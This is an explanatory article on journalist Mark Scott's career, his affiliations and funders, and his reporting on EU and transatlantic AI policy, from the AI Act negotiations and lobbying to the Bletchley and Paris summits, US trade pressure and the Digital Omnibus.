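# Mark Scott's reporting and analysis of European and transatlantic AI policy

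## Who Mark Scott is and what he writes about

Mark Scott is a journalist and policy analyst who writes about how governments try to regulate technology, especially in Brussels, London and Washington. He covered European technology for the New York Times, became chief technology correspondent at the political news organisation POLITICO, and in September 2024 joined the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. He also publishes a newsletter, Digital Politics. He wrote about privacy, competition law and social media before artificial intelligence, and he still covers all of them.

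His work is useful as a record of AI policy mostly because he kept covering the same institutions. The European Union negotiated its AI rules through the same bodies that had handled the privacy and competition disputes of the decade before, and several of the same American companies pressured them both times. Scott has followed those bodies as a reporter, then as a newsletter writer, and now as a fellow at an organisation that tries to shape policy itself. What and how much a reader can learn from a piece depends on which of those jobs he had when he wrote it.

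### Career

Before he wrote about AI, Scott covered green technology, macroeconomics and European politics as a foreign correspondent at Bloomberg Businessweek. He then spent almost a decade at the New York Times, where, according to the Atlantic Council's announcement of his appointment, he covered the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and Silicon Valley's rise as a global political power.

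Two of his New York Times articles from 2015 give a fair idea of what he covered. In May he described Facebook as "the latest American tech giant that Europeans love to hate". According to Social Media Today's account of the article, officials in France, Germany and Belgium were investigating whether Facebook's new privacy policy broke their laws. Mobile carriers complained that owning both WhatsApp and its own messaging service gave Facebook a virtual monopoly over phone messaging, although Europe's antitrust authorities had approved the WhatsApp purchase. Facebook had raised its European lobbying budget to more than half a million dollars. The article also mentioned a pending court case about whether the company could keep moving Europeans' data to the United States as freely as before.

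That case ended on 6 October 2015, and Scott wrote the newspaper's report on the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that let thousands of companies transfer personal data across the Atlantic. The ABA Journal's *EU court strikes down agreement for digital transfers of personal data*, which summarises the New York Times coverage, reports that the court was mainly worried about the US government's easy access to data about some 500 million EU citizens. An Austrian law student had brought the case after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The decision took effect at once and left regulators in each of the 28 member states to work out what companies could still do. The EU and the US agreed on a replacement in 2016, which the same court struck down in 2020.

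In both stories, a European authority applies European law to an American company, with transatlantic trade at stake. Scott returns to that situation repeatedly in his later reporting on AI.

Scott led POLITICO's technology coverage and wrote its weekly newsletter on transatlantic technology policy, Digital Bridge. On 2 September 2024 he moved to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which is best known for tracing online disinformation campaigns. He works in its Democracy + Tech Initiative, which studies and promotes digital regulation.

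### News reports, newsletters and think-tank analysis

Scott's news reports, many written with colleagues, reveal the least about his own opinions. POLITICO's March 2024 investigation of the contest over AI rules, for instance, carries several bylines. News reporters attribute claims to officials, companies and documents, and outsiders can't tell who wrote which sentence under a joint byline. Readers can infer little beyond what Scott and his editors thought important and whom they managed to talk to.

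Scott gives his own opinions in the newsletters. In *The Global South's missing voice in AI*, an August edition of Digital Bridge, Scott (2023) opened with a joke about going back to the office, then wrote that voices from the Global South were "worryingly absent" from the race to regulate AI. A news report could establish that they were absent, but calling this worrying is Scott's own judgement. He made another judgement in the same edition when he wrote that Russia and China were not the disinformation masterminds that many people took them for.

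Scott writes Digital Politics in the same way, without POLITICO's backing. In *Digital Politics at 100* (2026), the hundredth edition, he counted just under 260,000 words over 22 months, or about 2,600 words an issue. A monthly edition is free, and paying subscribers get at least one newsletter a week. He had Anthropic's Claude chart his most common phrases, and social media and artificial intelligence ranked high, along with Donald Trump and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and wider risks to society. In May 2026, he wrote about what it would cost a country to build its own AI, how protecting children online can reduce privacy, and the use of AI to profile American voters.

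Scott states his views openly here. "I do not like social media bans," he wrote in the hundredth edition, arguing that there is almost no evidence that they work. Much of that edition is a list of his own mistakes, and in it he also admitted to "a bias toward Western digital policymaking". He had noticed early, in the 2023 Digital Bridge edition, that poorer countries had little say in the AI debate, but by his own account he still paid too little attention to the AI laws that governments outside the West were drafting.

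Scott's writing for the Atlantic Council also carries his name, but it is part of a programme with a stated purpose. The Atlantic Council hired him to study how to make platforms more transparent and accountable, to inform good practice in AI governance, and to help countries write digital policies "that promote democratic values". An analyst in that post starts from the premise that democratic governments should set rules for technology companies, and studies which rules to set and how to enforce them. His DFRLab profile page, *Mark Scott*, lists two analyses from October 2024. One treats Moldova's presidential election and its referendum on joining the EU as an urgent test of Russia's ability to interfere abroad. The other draws lessons from a year of online activity around the Israel–Hamas war. Readers can learn from such work what Scott recommends, but they can't always tell how much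 say he had in choosing the question.

Scott was already a participant in policy as well as an observer before September 2024. While at POLITICO, he also held a visiting fellowship at Brown University's Information Futures Lab, where he worked for over a year on how the big platforms should apply the EU's social media rules. According to Brown's page on the fellowship, *Mark Scott*, the work included advising regulators and policymakers on researchers' access to platform data, and two POLITICO newsletters drew on the project. Scott was open about arguing for something, and one of the newsletters is titled "I have a plan to fix social media". But he was advising regulators on a subject he also covered, and readers of his POLITICO newsletters from that period should know that.

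### Affiliations and funders

Besides his main post, Scott is a research fellow at the Centre for Digital Governance of the Hertie School, a public-policy university in Berlin, and sits on the international advisory board of RegulAite, a University of Amsterdam project on AI policymaking. *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor* (Hendrix, 2025) announced his part-time role at the nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, where he advises on editorial priorities and contributes analysis.

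Scott's closest role to government is on an advisory committee at Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content, requires Ofcom to have a committee that advises it on misinformation and disinformation. Research Live's *Ofcom forms online information advisory committee* names Scott among the five members, with the political philosopher Jeffrey Howard and Will Moy, who runs a social science research network. They serve three-year terms from 1 May 2025 under a chair from Ofcom's board, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications established Online Information Advisory Committee*. The committee does not issue rulings. When it set up the committee, Ofcom (2025) explained that it checks whether platforms have adequate systems against illegal content and material that harms children, and does not decide on individual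 posts.

In his May 2025 newsletter *A shift away from AI rulemaking*, Scott told subscribers about the committee's first meeting. The Atlantic Council's biography of him, *Mark Scott*, mentions Hertie and RegulAite but not his connection to Ofcom.

Several large technology companies help fund Scott's employer, the Atlantic Council. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) groups the year's cash donors by size of gift. Amazon Web Services gave between $500,000 and $999,999. Google gave between $250,000 and $499,999, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon itself each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. The chip maker Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir were one band lower. OpenAI and Anthropic are not named, though some donors are anonymous. Meta and Google had given more two years earlier. The *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) lists Meta at $1 million or above and Google at $500,000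 or above, so Meta's support fell by at least $750,000.

Governments also fund the Atlantic Council. In 2025, the US State Department, the US Defense Department and the embassy of the United Arab Emirates each gave $1 million or more, and the British government gave at least $500,000. Charities that want tighter rules for technology companies, including Luminate and Reset Tech, gave smaller amounts. The council's management and a board committee vet money from foreign governments, and the council publishes those donors' names.

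None of this is evidence that a donor or regulator changed anything Scott wrote. The donor lists cover the whole Council, which also works on energy, defence and finance, and they do not show who paid for the Democracy + Tech Initiative. The donors also want different things from regulation, so it is hard to predict which way any pressure would push. Still, Scott comments on platform rules while working for an organisation that the platforms help to fund, and he advises one of the regulators in his field. These ties could affect which subjects he picks, how strongly he criticises a particular institution, or what he learns in confidence and cannot publish. There is at least one sign of independence. A year into his Ofcom term, Scott wrote that Britain had become an "also-ran" in digital policymaking, although he was criticising the country's governments and not the regulator.

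### How the EU makes a law

In much of his writing on AI, Scott assumes readers know how the EU makes laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose most legislation. Its proposals go to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Each works out its own version, and both must then approve the same text. In the Council, most laws need the votes of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35 percent of the population between them can block a law, so even the three largest member states need a fourth.

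Once Parliament and Council have their positions, a small group of negotiators from each meets with the Commission to settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The negotiators trade concessions on one article for gains on another. Both institutions then vote on the compromise in public, but they are usually reluctant to reopen it. Because the decisive bargaining happens in private, reporting from Brussels relies heavily on leaked drafts and officials who will talk, and lobbyists try to reach the negotiators before a deal closes.

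The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, took this route. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The member states settled their position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators struck a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the Commission had written its draft, so lawmakers had to fit a new kind of product into an existing bill.

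### What the AI Act requires

The Commission designed the act to sort uses of AI by risk, on the theory that the same technique can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet | Nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU |
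| High-risk | Software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers; AI safety components in medical devices | Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system conforms before they sell it |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content |
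| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | The act adds almost nothing |

The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, and this category costs companies the most. The EU has since softened its approach through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital laws and delay parts of the act.

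A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, does not fit rules based on how AI is used, because it can do many tasks and other companies can build it into almost anything. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for the companies that make such models. These companies must document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the model's maker is responsible for the model, and the software firm must meet the high-risk duties for the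 tool.

### The Brussels effect

Countries outside the EU watch these laws closely because EU rules spread abroad without any treaty, as companies and governments adopt them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect and explains it mainly in economic terms. The EU has around 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, so few large companies can afford to leave, and its rules are often the strictest a company faces. If making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate European version, the company will follow the European rule everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rule into their own law, sometimes at the urging of domestic firms that already comply in order to export and want their competitors to bear the same cost.

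Every step of that argument can fail. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide in 2018, as the theory would predict. But when Meta launched its social network Threads in July 2023, it left the EU out until December. A company can do this whenever it can split its product by region at low cost. Governments are also slow to copy EU laws. Scott considers Brazil's AI bill, with its risk-based approach and its requirement that companies assess risks, the closest foreign counterpart to the EU's AI law, but Brazil had still not enacted it in June 2026.

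## The contest over AI rules in 2023 and early 2024

In 2023 the EU was one of several places where governments were trying to write rules for AI. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, was negotiating a voluntary code, Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety, and the United States relied mainly on promises from its companies. Scott and five POLITICO colleagues reported on these efforts in March 2024. *Inside the shadowy global battle to tame the world's most dangerous technology* begins with Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, in Japan in October 2023, then covers the G7 talks, the British summit at Bletchley Park, the negotiations over the AI Act and company lobbying. Scott's own opinions from the period come from his newsletter and two recorded conversations in June 2023.

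The governments wanted different things. The Commission hoped other countries would move towards its own binding rules, and it wanted a voluntary code to cover the years before those rules applied. The White House preferred commitments that companies would accept, because Congress was not going to pass a law. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted his country to lead on the safety of the most advanced models. France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own, which eventually set them against the European Parliament.

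### The Trade and Technology Council and the G7 code

The voluntary code came partly out of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum where senior officials had met since 2021 to settle disputes and repair relations after Donald Trump's first term. Scott covered its fourth meeting, in Luleå in northern Sweden, at the end of May 2023. A few days later he assessed the meeting in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*.

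The council had worked on AI from early on, but on technical matters such as shared definitions and ways to measure risk. By the Luleå meeting it had a list of 65 key terms and three expert groups. Scott thought the work was useful to industry but that almost nobody else cared about it. Then ChatGPT made politicians want to be seen doing something. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, told Scott that the Commission had written a two-page note on a code of conduct, which she had handed to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch.

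Scott called the code "a wonderful headline" with no detail behind it, and said its outcome would be a "litmus test" for the council and for transatlantic relations. He doubted the two sides could agree on anything beyond platitudes. The companies that had invested most in AI were American, and he thought the White House was letting industry lead. Europe had few such companies and was already finishing a law. He still saw value in the council, which he said had agreed on export controls against Russia very quickly after the invasion of Ukraine because the officials already knew each other.

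That same month, he moderated a panel for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, and put his doubts to two of the officials involved. A non-binding code did not seem to him to have much force, though he conceded that he would always look for regulation because that was his beat. Helena Fu of the White House National Security Council answered that policymakers had to understand the technology before they could regulate it formally. She also thought it unreasonable to expect a big announcement from the council every six months, since the useful work took years. Alejandro Caínzos, from Vestager's office, argued that even if the EU finished the AI Act that year, the law would not really apply for about three years, and generative AI was growing too fast to wait.

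The G7 leaders adopted a code on 30 October 2023, about three weeks after Jourová's visit to Japan, which held the group's presidency that year. Under its eleven guiding principles, developers should reduce risks and misuse, report incidents, invest in cybersecurity and label AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traces the idea to the Luleå meeting. But the G7 had started its own talks, the Hiroshima process, on 19 May, twelve days before the Commission announced its plan there, so the council supplied at most an early draft.

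The code did better on Scott's test than he had feared. It arrived on time and had more substance than a two-page statement of good intentions. But he was right about enforcement, because no government can punish a company for ignoring the code.

### Bletchley Park and the argument over extreme risks

Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. US vice-president Kamala Harris, the head of the Commission and the UN secretary-general attended. Friends of Europe's *AI regulation* described China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, as the most unusual guest. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which Meyer (2023) assessed in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*.

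Scott had complained to Digital Bridge readers in August that the Global South had too little voice in the race to regulate AI. The G7 and the Trade and Technology Council fit his complaint, since neither has a member from the Global South. The Bletchley summit fits it less well, because Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all signed its declaration. However, the declaration was not binding, and the countries writing binding rules that autumn were European.

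Most of the criticism concerned the agenda. The British government had limited the summit to the safety of frontier foundation models, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explained. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation and independent oversight. An anonymous source in the same article said Harris's office had helped ensure that civil society groups were invited at all. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, later argued that fears for humanity's survival had often drawn attention away from the harms companies were already causing and from enforcing existing laws.

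The summit's defenders had a reasonable case. Before the meeting, an article in PoliticsHome warned that AI could help people design biological and cyber weapons, and argued that there was no shared understanding of such risks. No country could deal with them alone. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* compared AI with the internet, whose designers had not expected people to abuse it and had built it without security in mind. No summit like Bletchley was held for the internet, and its users now face cyberattacks every day as a result.

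Matt Clifford, a British government adviser on AI safety, gave a more practical reason. Governments had developed nuclear weapons themselves, so they knew how the technology was progressing. But private companies were building advanced AI, and Clifford told TIME that until 2023 governments had no established way of talking to OpenAI or Anthropic as they did to each other. This argument holds even for someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, because a government needs information to judge whether the danger is real. It is a weaker answer to Schaake, because a summit worth holding can still take up political attention that other problems need.

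Scott's sympathies were closer to the critics. An edition of Politico's *Digital Bridge* titled "AI reality check" had a summary line to the effect that ChatGPT mania was pushing aside AI problems that can harm society. That line was about the excitement over ChatGPT, and he gave his fuller verdict on the summit only later.

### The fight over foundation models

While the diplomats worked on voluntary codes, the EU nearly lost its binding law, the AI Act, in a dispute over foundation models, as negotiators then called general-purpose AI models. The member states' version of the act covered general-purpose systems but left the hard questions to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to classify as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this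 would cover many harmless activities. By June, Parliament had settled on separate duties for foundation models, regardless of how they would be used.

The disagreement was about whether the danger comes from an AI model or from how it is used. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, or can explain how to make a weapon, every product built on it may inherit the problem. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool usually cannot inspect or retrain someone else's model, so Parliament wanted the model's developer to deal with the problem. The opposing view was that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, and the same model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants, so the law should regulate the ranking of applicants rather than the model.

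In October the negotiators seemed close to a tiered system, with outside audits for the most capable models. Then, in a Council working group around 10 November, France and Germany, joined by Italy, opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They were the three largest member states and needed only one more government to block the law. Tech Policy Press reported that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as they left the room he gave the law at most a 10 percent chance. Five days later he put it at 50 percent.

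The three governments set out their alternative in a paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", in which companies would follow codes of conduct and face sanctions only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong. Developers would also publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. The governments saw the risk "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Voss, who had resisted the stricter idea in March, now rejected this one too. In a post quoted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), he wrote that even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency and cybersecurity, which was exactly what the AI Act would require.

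Time was short, because European elections in June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament and Commission. On 28 November Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks, sent the other governments a compromise in a Council of the EU note (2023). It dropped the term "foundation model" and gave every developer of a general-purpose model a basic set of duties, including evaluation, documentation and a summary of training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. A model would be presumed to have the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A model could also fall into the stricter group if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

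The compromise also included codes, which the three governments had wanted. A company could follow an approved code of practice to show that it met its duties. A company that refused had to prove to the Commission in some other way that it met the same duties.

Negotiators provisionally settled the issue during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, on terms that Agence Europe described as close to the Commission's attempted compromise. They reached a deal on the whole law late on 8 December, after more than 33 hours of talks that week. By then, live face recognition had become the harder problem, according to *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023).

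| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | Foundation models, through codes only | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Role of codes | Secondary | Replace legal duties | One way to show compliance |
| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines |

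The adopted law lowered the computing threshold to a tenth of the November figure, so it covered more models than the compromise would have. Some later accounts misstate the outcome. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, from a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, states that self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed. The mistake is understandable because Deutsch's report on the night of the deal also mentioned a voluntary code for the riskiest models, but the duties behind that code are mandatory. The three governments got a lighter regime than Parliament had sought, but they lost the argument that the law should not regulate models.

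### Lobbying and its results

The best documentary evidence on the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 during the talks. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and its language is partisan, but it counted meetings from official registers and published company papers it had obtained through freedom of information requests. The report is therefore a good check on accounts based on reporters' sources, including POLITICO's investigation.

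Senior Commission officials recorded 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry, compared with 56 percent over the previous four years. The busiest month was March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache made their high-risk proposal.

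The papers are more revealing than the counts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' own format, with a column for its preferred wording. Microsoft wrote on 13 October that the act should focus on only the most capable foundation models. The tiered plan became public four days later, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside information. That seems likely, although the company might have guessed where the talks were heading. Within days, Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models. Microsoft and Google therefore disagreed about the tier, even though all these companies wanted fewer duties.

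In August, the US government also sent European policymakers suggested edits, POLITICO reported at the time. One edit would have let experts who check foundation models be only "sufficiently" independent.

Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should address the risk of applications, not the technology. A source close to the French start-up Mistral similarly told The Express Tribune that the company favoured hard rules for products. Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral and France's digital minister until 2022, went further and argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by technology associations, criticised unclear and conflicting definitions. The criticism was fair, because the text was still changing every few weeks.

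These reasons also suited the people who gave them, because rules on applications move the cost from a model's developer to its customers. The reasons could still be true, but researchers with no product to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton, disputed the conclusion. They warned in an open letter in November that self-regulation would probably fall far short of what safety required. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, objected that the three governments' plan had no outside check on whether companies kept their promises.

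Corporate Europe Observatory claimed that Big Tech had largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. The law adopted in 2024 supports only part of that claim. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, but the law requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. The companies also failed to keep models outside the law. However, Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the law does not oblige developers to hire outside auditors for their models.

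Industry won more on high-risk systems. The Commission's original draft treated every system in certain fields, such as employment, as high-risk. The final law lets a company exempt its own system in such a field if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. Parliament's legal service had warned that an early version of this exemption left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves, and more than a hundred civil society organisations opposed it.

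The meeting counts show who had access, but they don't show what people discussed or prove that the meetings changed the text. Industry would probably have had more meetings than charities under any system, because more companies had something at stake. In September 2021, during talks on an earlier EU technology law, the Atlantic Council invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple, one of the council's funders. According to SOMO, no notes exist. Scott joined the Atlantic Council three years later.

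National ambition explains at least as much of the November revolt as American lobbying does. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a start-up backed by SAP and Bosch, and a former French minister argued Mistral's case. But European and American interests overlapped. Mistral's investors already included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In February 2024, a few weeks after the member states had approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company.

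## From AI safety to competitiveness after 2025

### The Paris summit

France hosted the third AI summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after the Bletchley Park summit. A few days earlier, Scott predicted in a newsletter article, *What you need to know about France's AI Action Summit*, that the hosts would talk mostly about innovation and fold safety, the main subject of the British meeting, into wider discussions of governance. He expected the closing communiqué to mention human rights, openness and regulation, but thought a voluntary statement would not be worth much. He also predicted that governments would postpone further oversight of AI during 2025 for the sake of competitiveness, even in the EU and South Korea, which had already passed comprehensive laws.

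In Scott's account, the French did worry about AI's dangers, but less about human extinction than about a few companies controlling the infrastructure behind advanced AI. They therefore advocated open-source, community-led "public interest AI". They also wanted to promote French companies, especially Mistral, and he called the summit a roadshow for President Emmanuel Macron to attract foreign investment. He found it ironic that the French government would praise regulation in public after Macron had tried to weaken the AI Act at the last minute.

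Scott's DFRLab report from the summit, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), came out on the second day. Macron had told the audience that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, and companies promised another €150 billion over five years. US Vice President JD Vance said his country led in AI and planned to keep its lead. Donald Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

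Scott's preview was mostly accurate. The communiqué covered safety, inclusion and sustainability alongside economic aims, and India hosted the next summit a year later, as he had guessed. But he did not foresee that the United States and Britain would refuse to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In January, Scott had described the institute as weak in *Postcard from London* because few AI companies had accepted its oversight and it relied on its American counterpart to get the biggest ones to take part.

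Scott thought better of the Bletchley summit after the one in Paris. He wrote that Britain may have focused too heavily on safety in 2023, but had at least tried to bring countries, including China, together to discuss how to prevent a catastrophe. His contrast is fair on subject matter but weaker on attendance, because China also came to Paris and signed the communiqué.

In his report from Paris, which covered Europe backing away from the AI Act, Scott also wrongly described the act as banning specific "high-risk" uses. Those uses remain legal under conditions. The bans cover a separate list of practices, including, with narrow exceptions, software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. They had taken effect on 2 February, nine days before the report appeared. Scott also wrote that companies must conduct audits before they release advanced models, but the act does not oblige them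 to hire outside auditors. Both errors make the law look stricter than it is.

By May 2025 Scott was telling subscribers that a desire to use AI for economic benefit and national security had replaced the drive to regulate it. A month later, in *Platform governance*, Scott (2025) supported this with a timeline by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, which shows a steady stream of national and international measures until 2025 and then mainly White House executive orders. The timeline is good evidence that governments were introducing fewer new measures, although it covers only a few months of 2025 and leaves out how they applied existing laws. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, surveyed citizens in six countries and found that they did not favour deregulation.

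### The Euro stack

Supporters of the Euro stack want Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, from chips and cloud services to software. Cristina Caffarra, an Italian economist who leads the campaign, has advised Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as well as antitrust officials on both sides of the Atlantic. Scott reported and criticised her case for it in the same newsletter as his Paris preview.

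Caffarra told an audience in Brussels on 31 January 2025 that it was a disgrace that her video calls with the Commission ran on Microsoft Teams. She said Europe was "a colony" and had made a massive mistake by putting its energy into regulation. Her supporters reason that a rule can change how an American company behaves but cannot create a European competitor. Without one, Europe has no alternative if the company or the US government makes demands that Europe dislikes. Caffarra's remedy was to buy European first.

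Scott agreed that relying on a handful of companies was unsustainable, wherever they came from, but he asked who would pay for European alternatives. Private investors had failed to fund them for years, which left the taxpayer, and citizens might then pay more for the services than they already did. He also thought the campaigners had misread India, whose "India Stack" some of them admired. As he understood it, India had mostly opened up data held in separate systems so that companies and the government could build new services on it, rather than setting out to replace American infrastructure piece by piece.

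His main objection was that the Euro stack would change who owned the tech giants without reducing their power. He doubted that the same people would complain about Meta if it were based in Paris. He preferred that Europeans take the best technology from abroad, including from Japan and South Korea, and build local services on top of it.

The remark about Meta is a weak argument, because a proposal can be right even if its supporters have selfish motives. It also doesn't address the risk that a foreign government might cut off a service, which has little to do with how many companies supply it. That risk became more concrete in 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its most advanced models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), the order came within days of a fictional scenario about Europe's future that had set such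 an event in 2029.

European officials had already moved towards Caffarra's position. In early March 2026, after two weeks of conversations in Brussels, Scott reported in *Postcard from Brussels* that even staunch American allies in Eastern Europe and the Baltics no longer saw Washington as a trusted partner in the short term. Public investment in European alternatives had become one of the EU's priorities. Some officials working on defence still feared that removing American cloud services would create vulnerabilities, and some watching budgets disliked giving money to old industrial companies, which were often the only ones able to offer a replacement.

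Scott's question about what the money would achieve has held up better than his suspicion of motives. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that even successful European AI companies pass much of the value they create to American AI labs and cloud providers. It mentions DeepL, a German translation company that has partnered with Amazon's cloud business. Subsidies and lighter rules do not change that. Large American technology companies are less dominant as owners, however. In a ranking by Saari that Scott published, the French public investor Bpifrance was the most central backer of European AI start-ups, and Nvidia, in sixth place, was the only large American technology company on the list.

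*Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, comes close to Scott's alternative. It advises Europe to regulate well and adopt the world's best AI instead of trying to match American models. The order to Anthropic is a problem for both this advice and Scott's, because Europeans can only adopt what other governments allow them to buy.

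### American trade pressure

At the start of 2026, in *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?*, Scott (2026) expected Washington to promote American AI infrastructure abroad, link trade deals to promises not to pass comprehensive AI laws, and step up its attacks on foreign competition and online safety rules. He thought it almost certain that the United States would bring EU digital law, including the AI Act, into the transatlantic trade dispute, perhaps through higher tariffs on European goods.

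Tariffs on goods made sense because of the trade balance. The United States sells Europe far more digital services than it buys, so a US tax on imported digital services would affect almost nobody in Europe. But the United States buys more goods from Europe than it sells there, and a tariff on French cheese or German car parts would hurt people with influence over their governments. EU officials would then have to choose between keeping their digital rules and protecting their exporters.

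On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, and the White House needed another legal basis for them. In his March newsletter Scott pointed to Section 301, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that it considers unfair to American companies. He expected the coming investigations to focus on national taxes on digital services and on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. He thought American companies cared more about these than about the online safety rules that some in the White House attacked as censorship.

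Britain is a partial test of Scott's forecasts. It had signed a technology memorandum with the United States that covered exports of AI models and data centres, aligned policy and joint work on AI standards. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the talks were only partly back on track by October 2026, because the two sides could not agree on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Washington had also threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Scott was therefore right that trade pressure would target digital policy, particularly taxes. The evidence for his forecast about AI is weaker, because the memorandum aligns AI policy but does not include a promise not to legislate, and AI law did not hold up the talks.

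The direction was also fairly easy to guess. A month before the forecast, Scott had written for paying subscribers about how Washington had linked digital policy to a series of new trade deals.

The EU gave way only in part. In March Scott predicted that it would lean more on competition law and enforce the Digital Services Act less aggressively. Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, reported in July that the Commission had fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million over restrictions in its app store. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act was moving from social media posts to physical goods, with a €550 million fine for the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. Both developments fit Scott's forecast, though on 24 July the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok did not protect minors well enough.

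### The Digital Omnibus

Scott had predicted that even the EU would postpone AI oversight, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to do so in its Digital Omnibus. One bill in the package would amend the AI Act, and another would change laws on data and privacy. The Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
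|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

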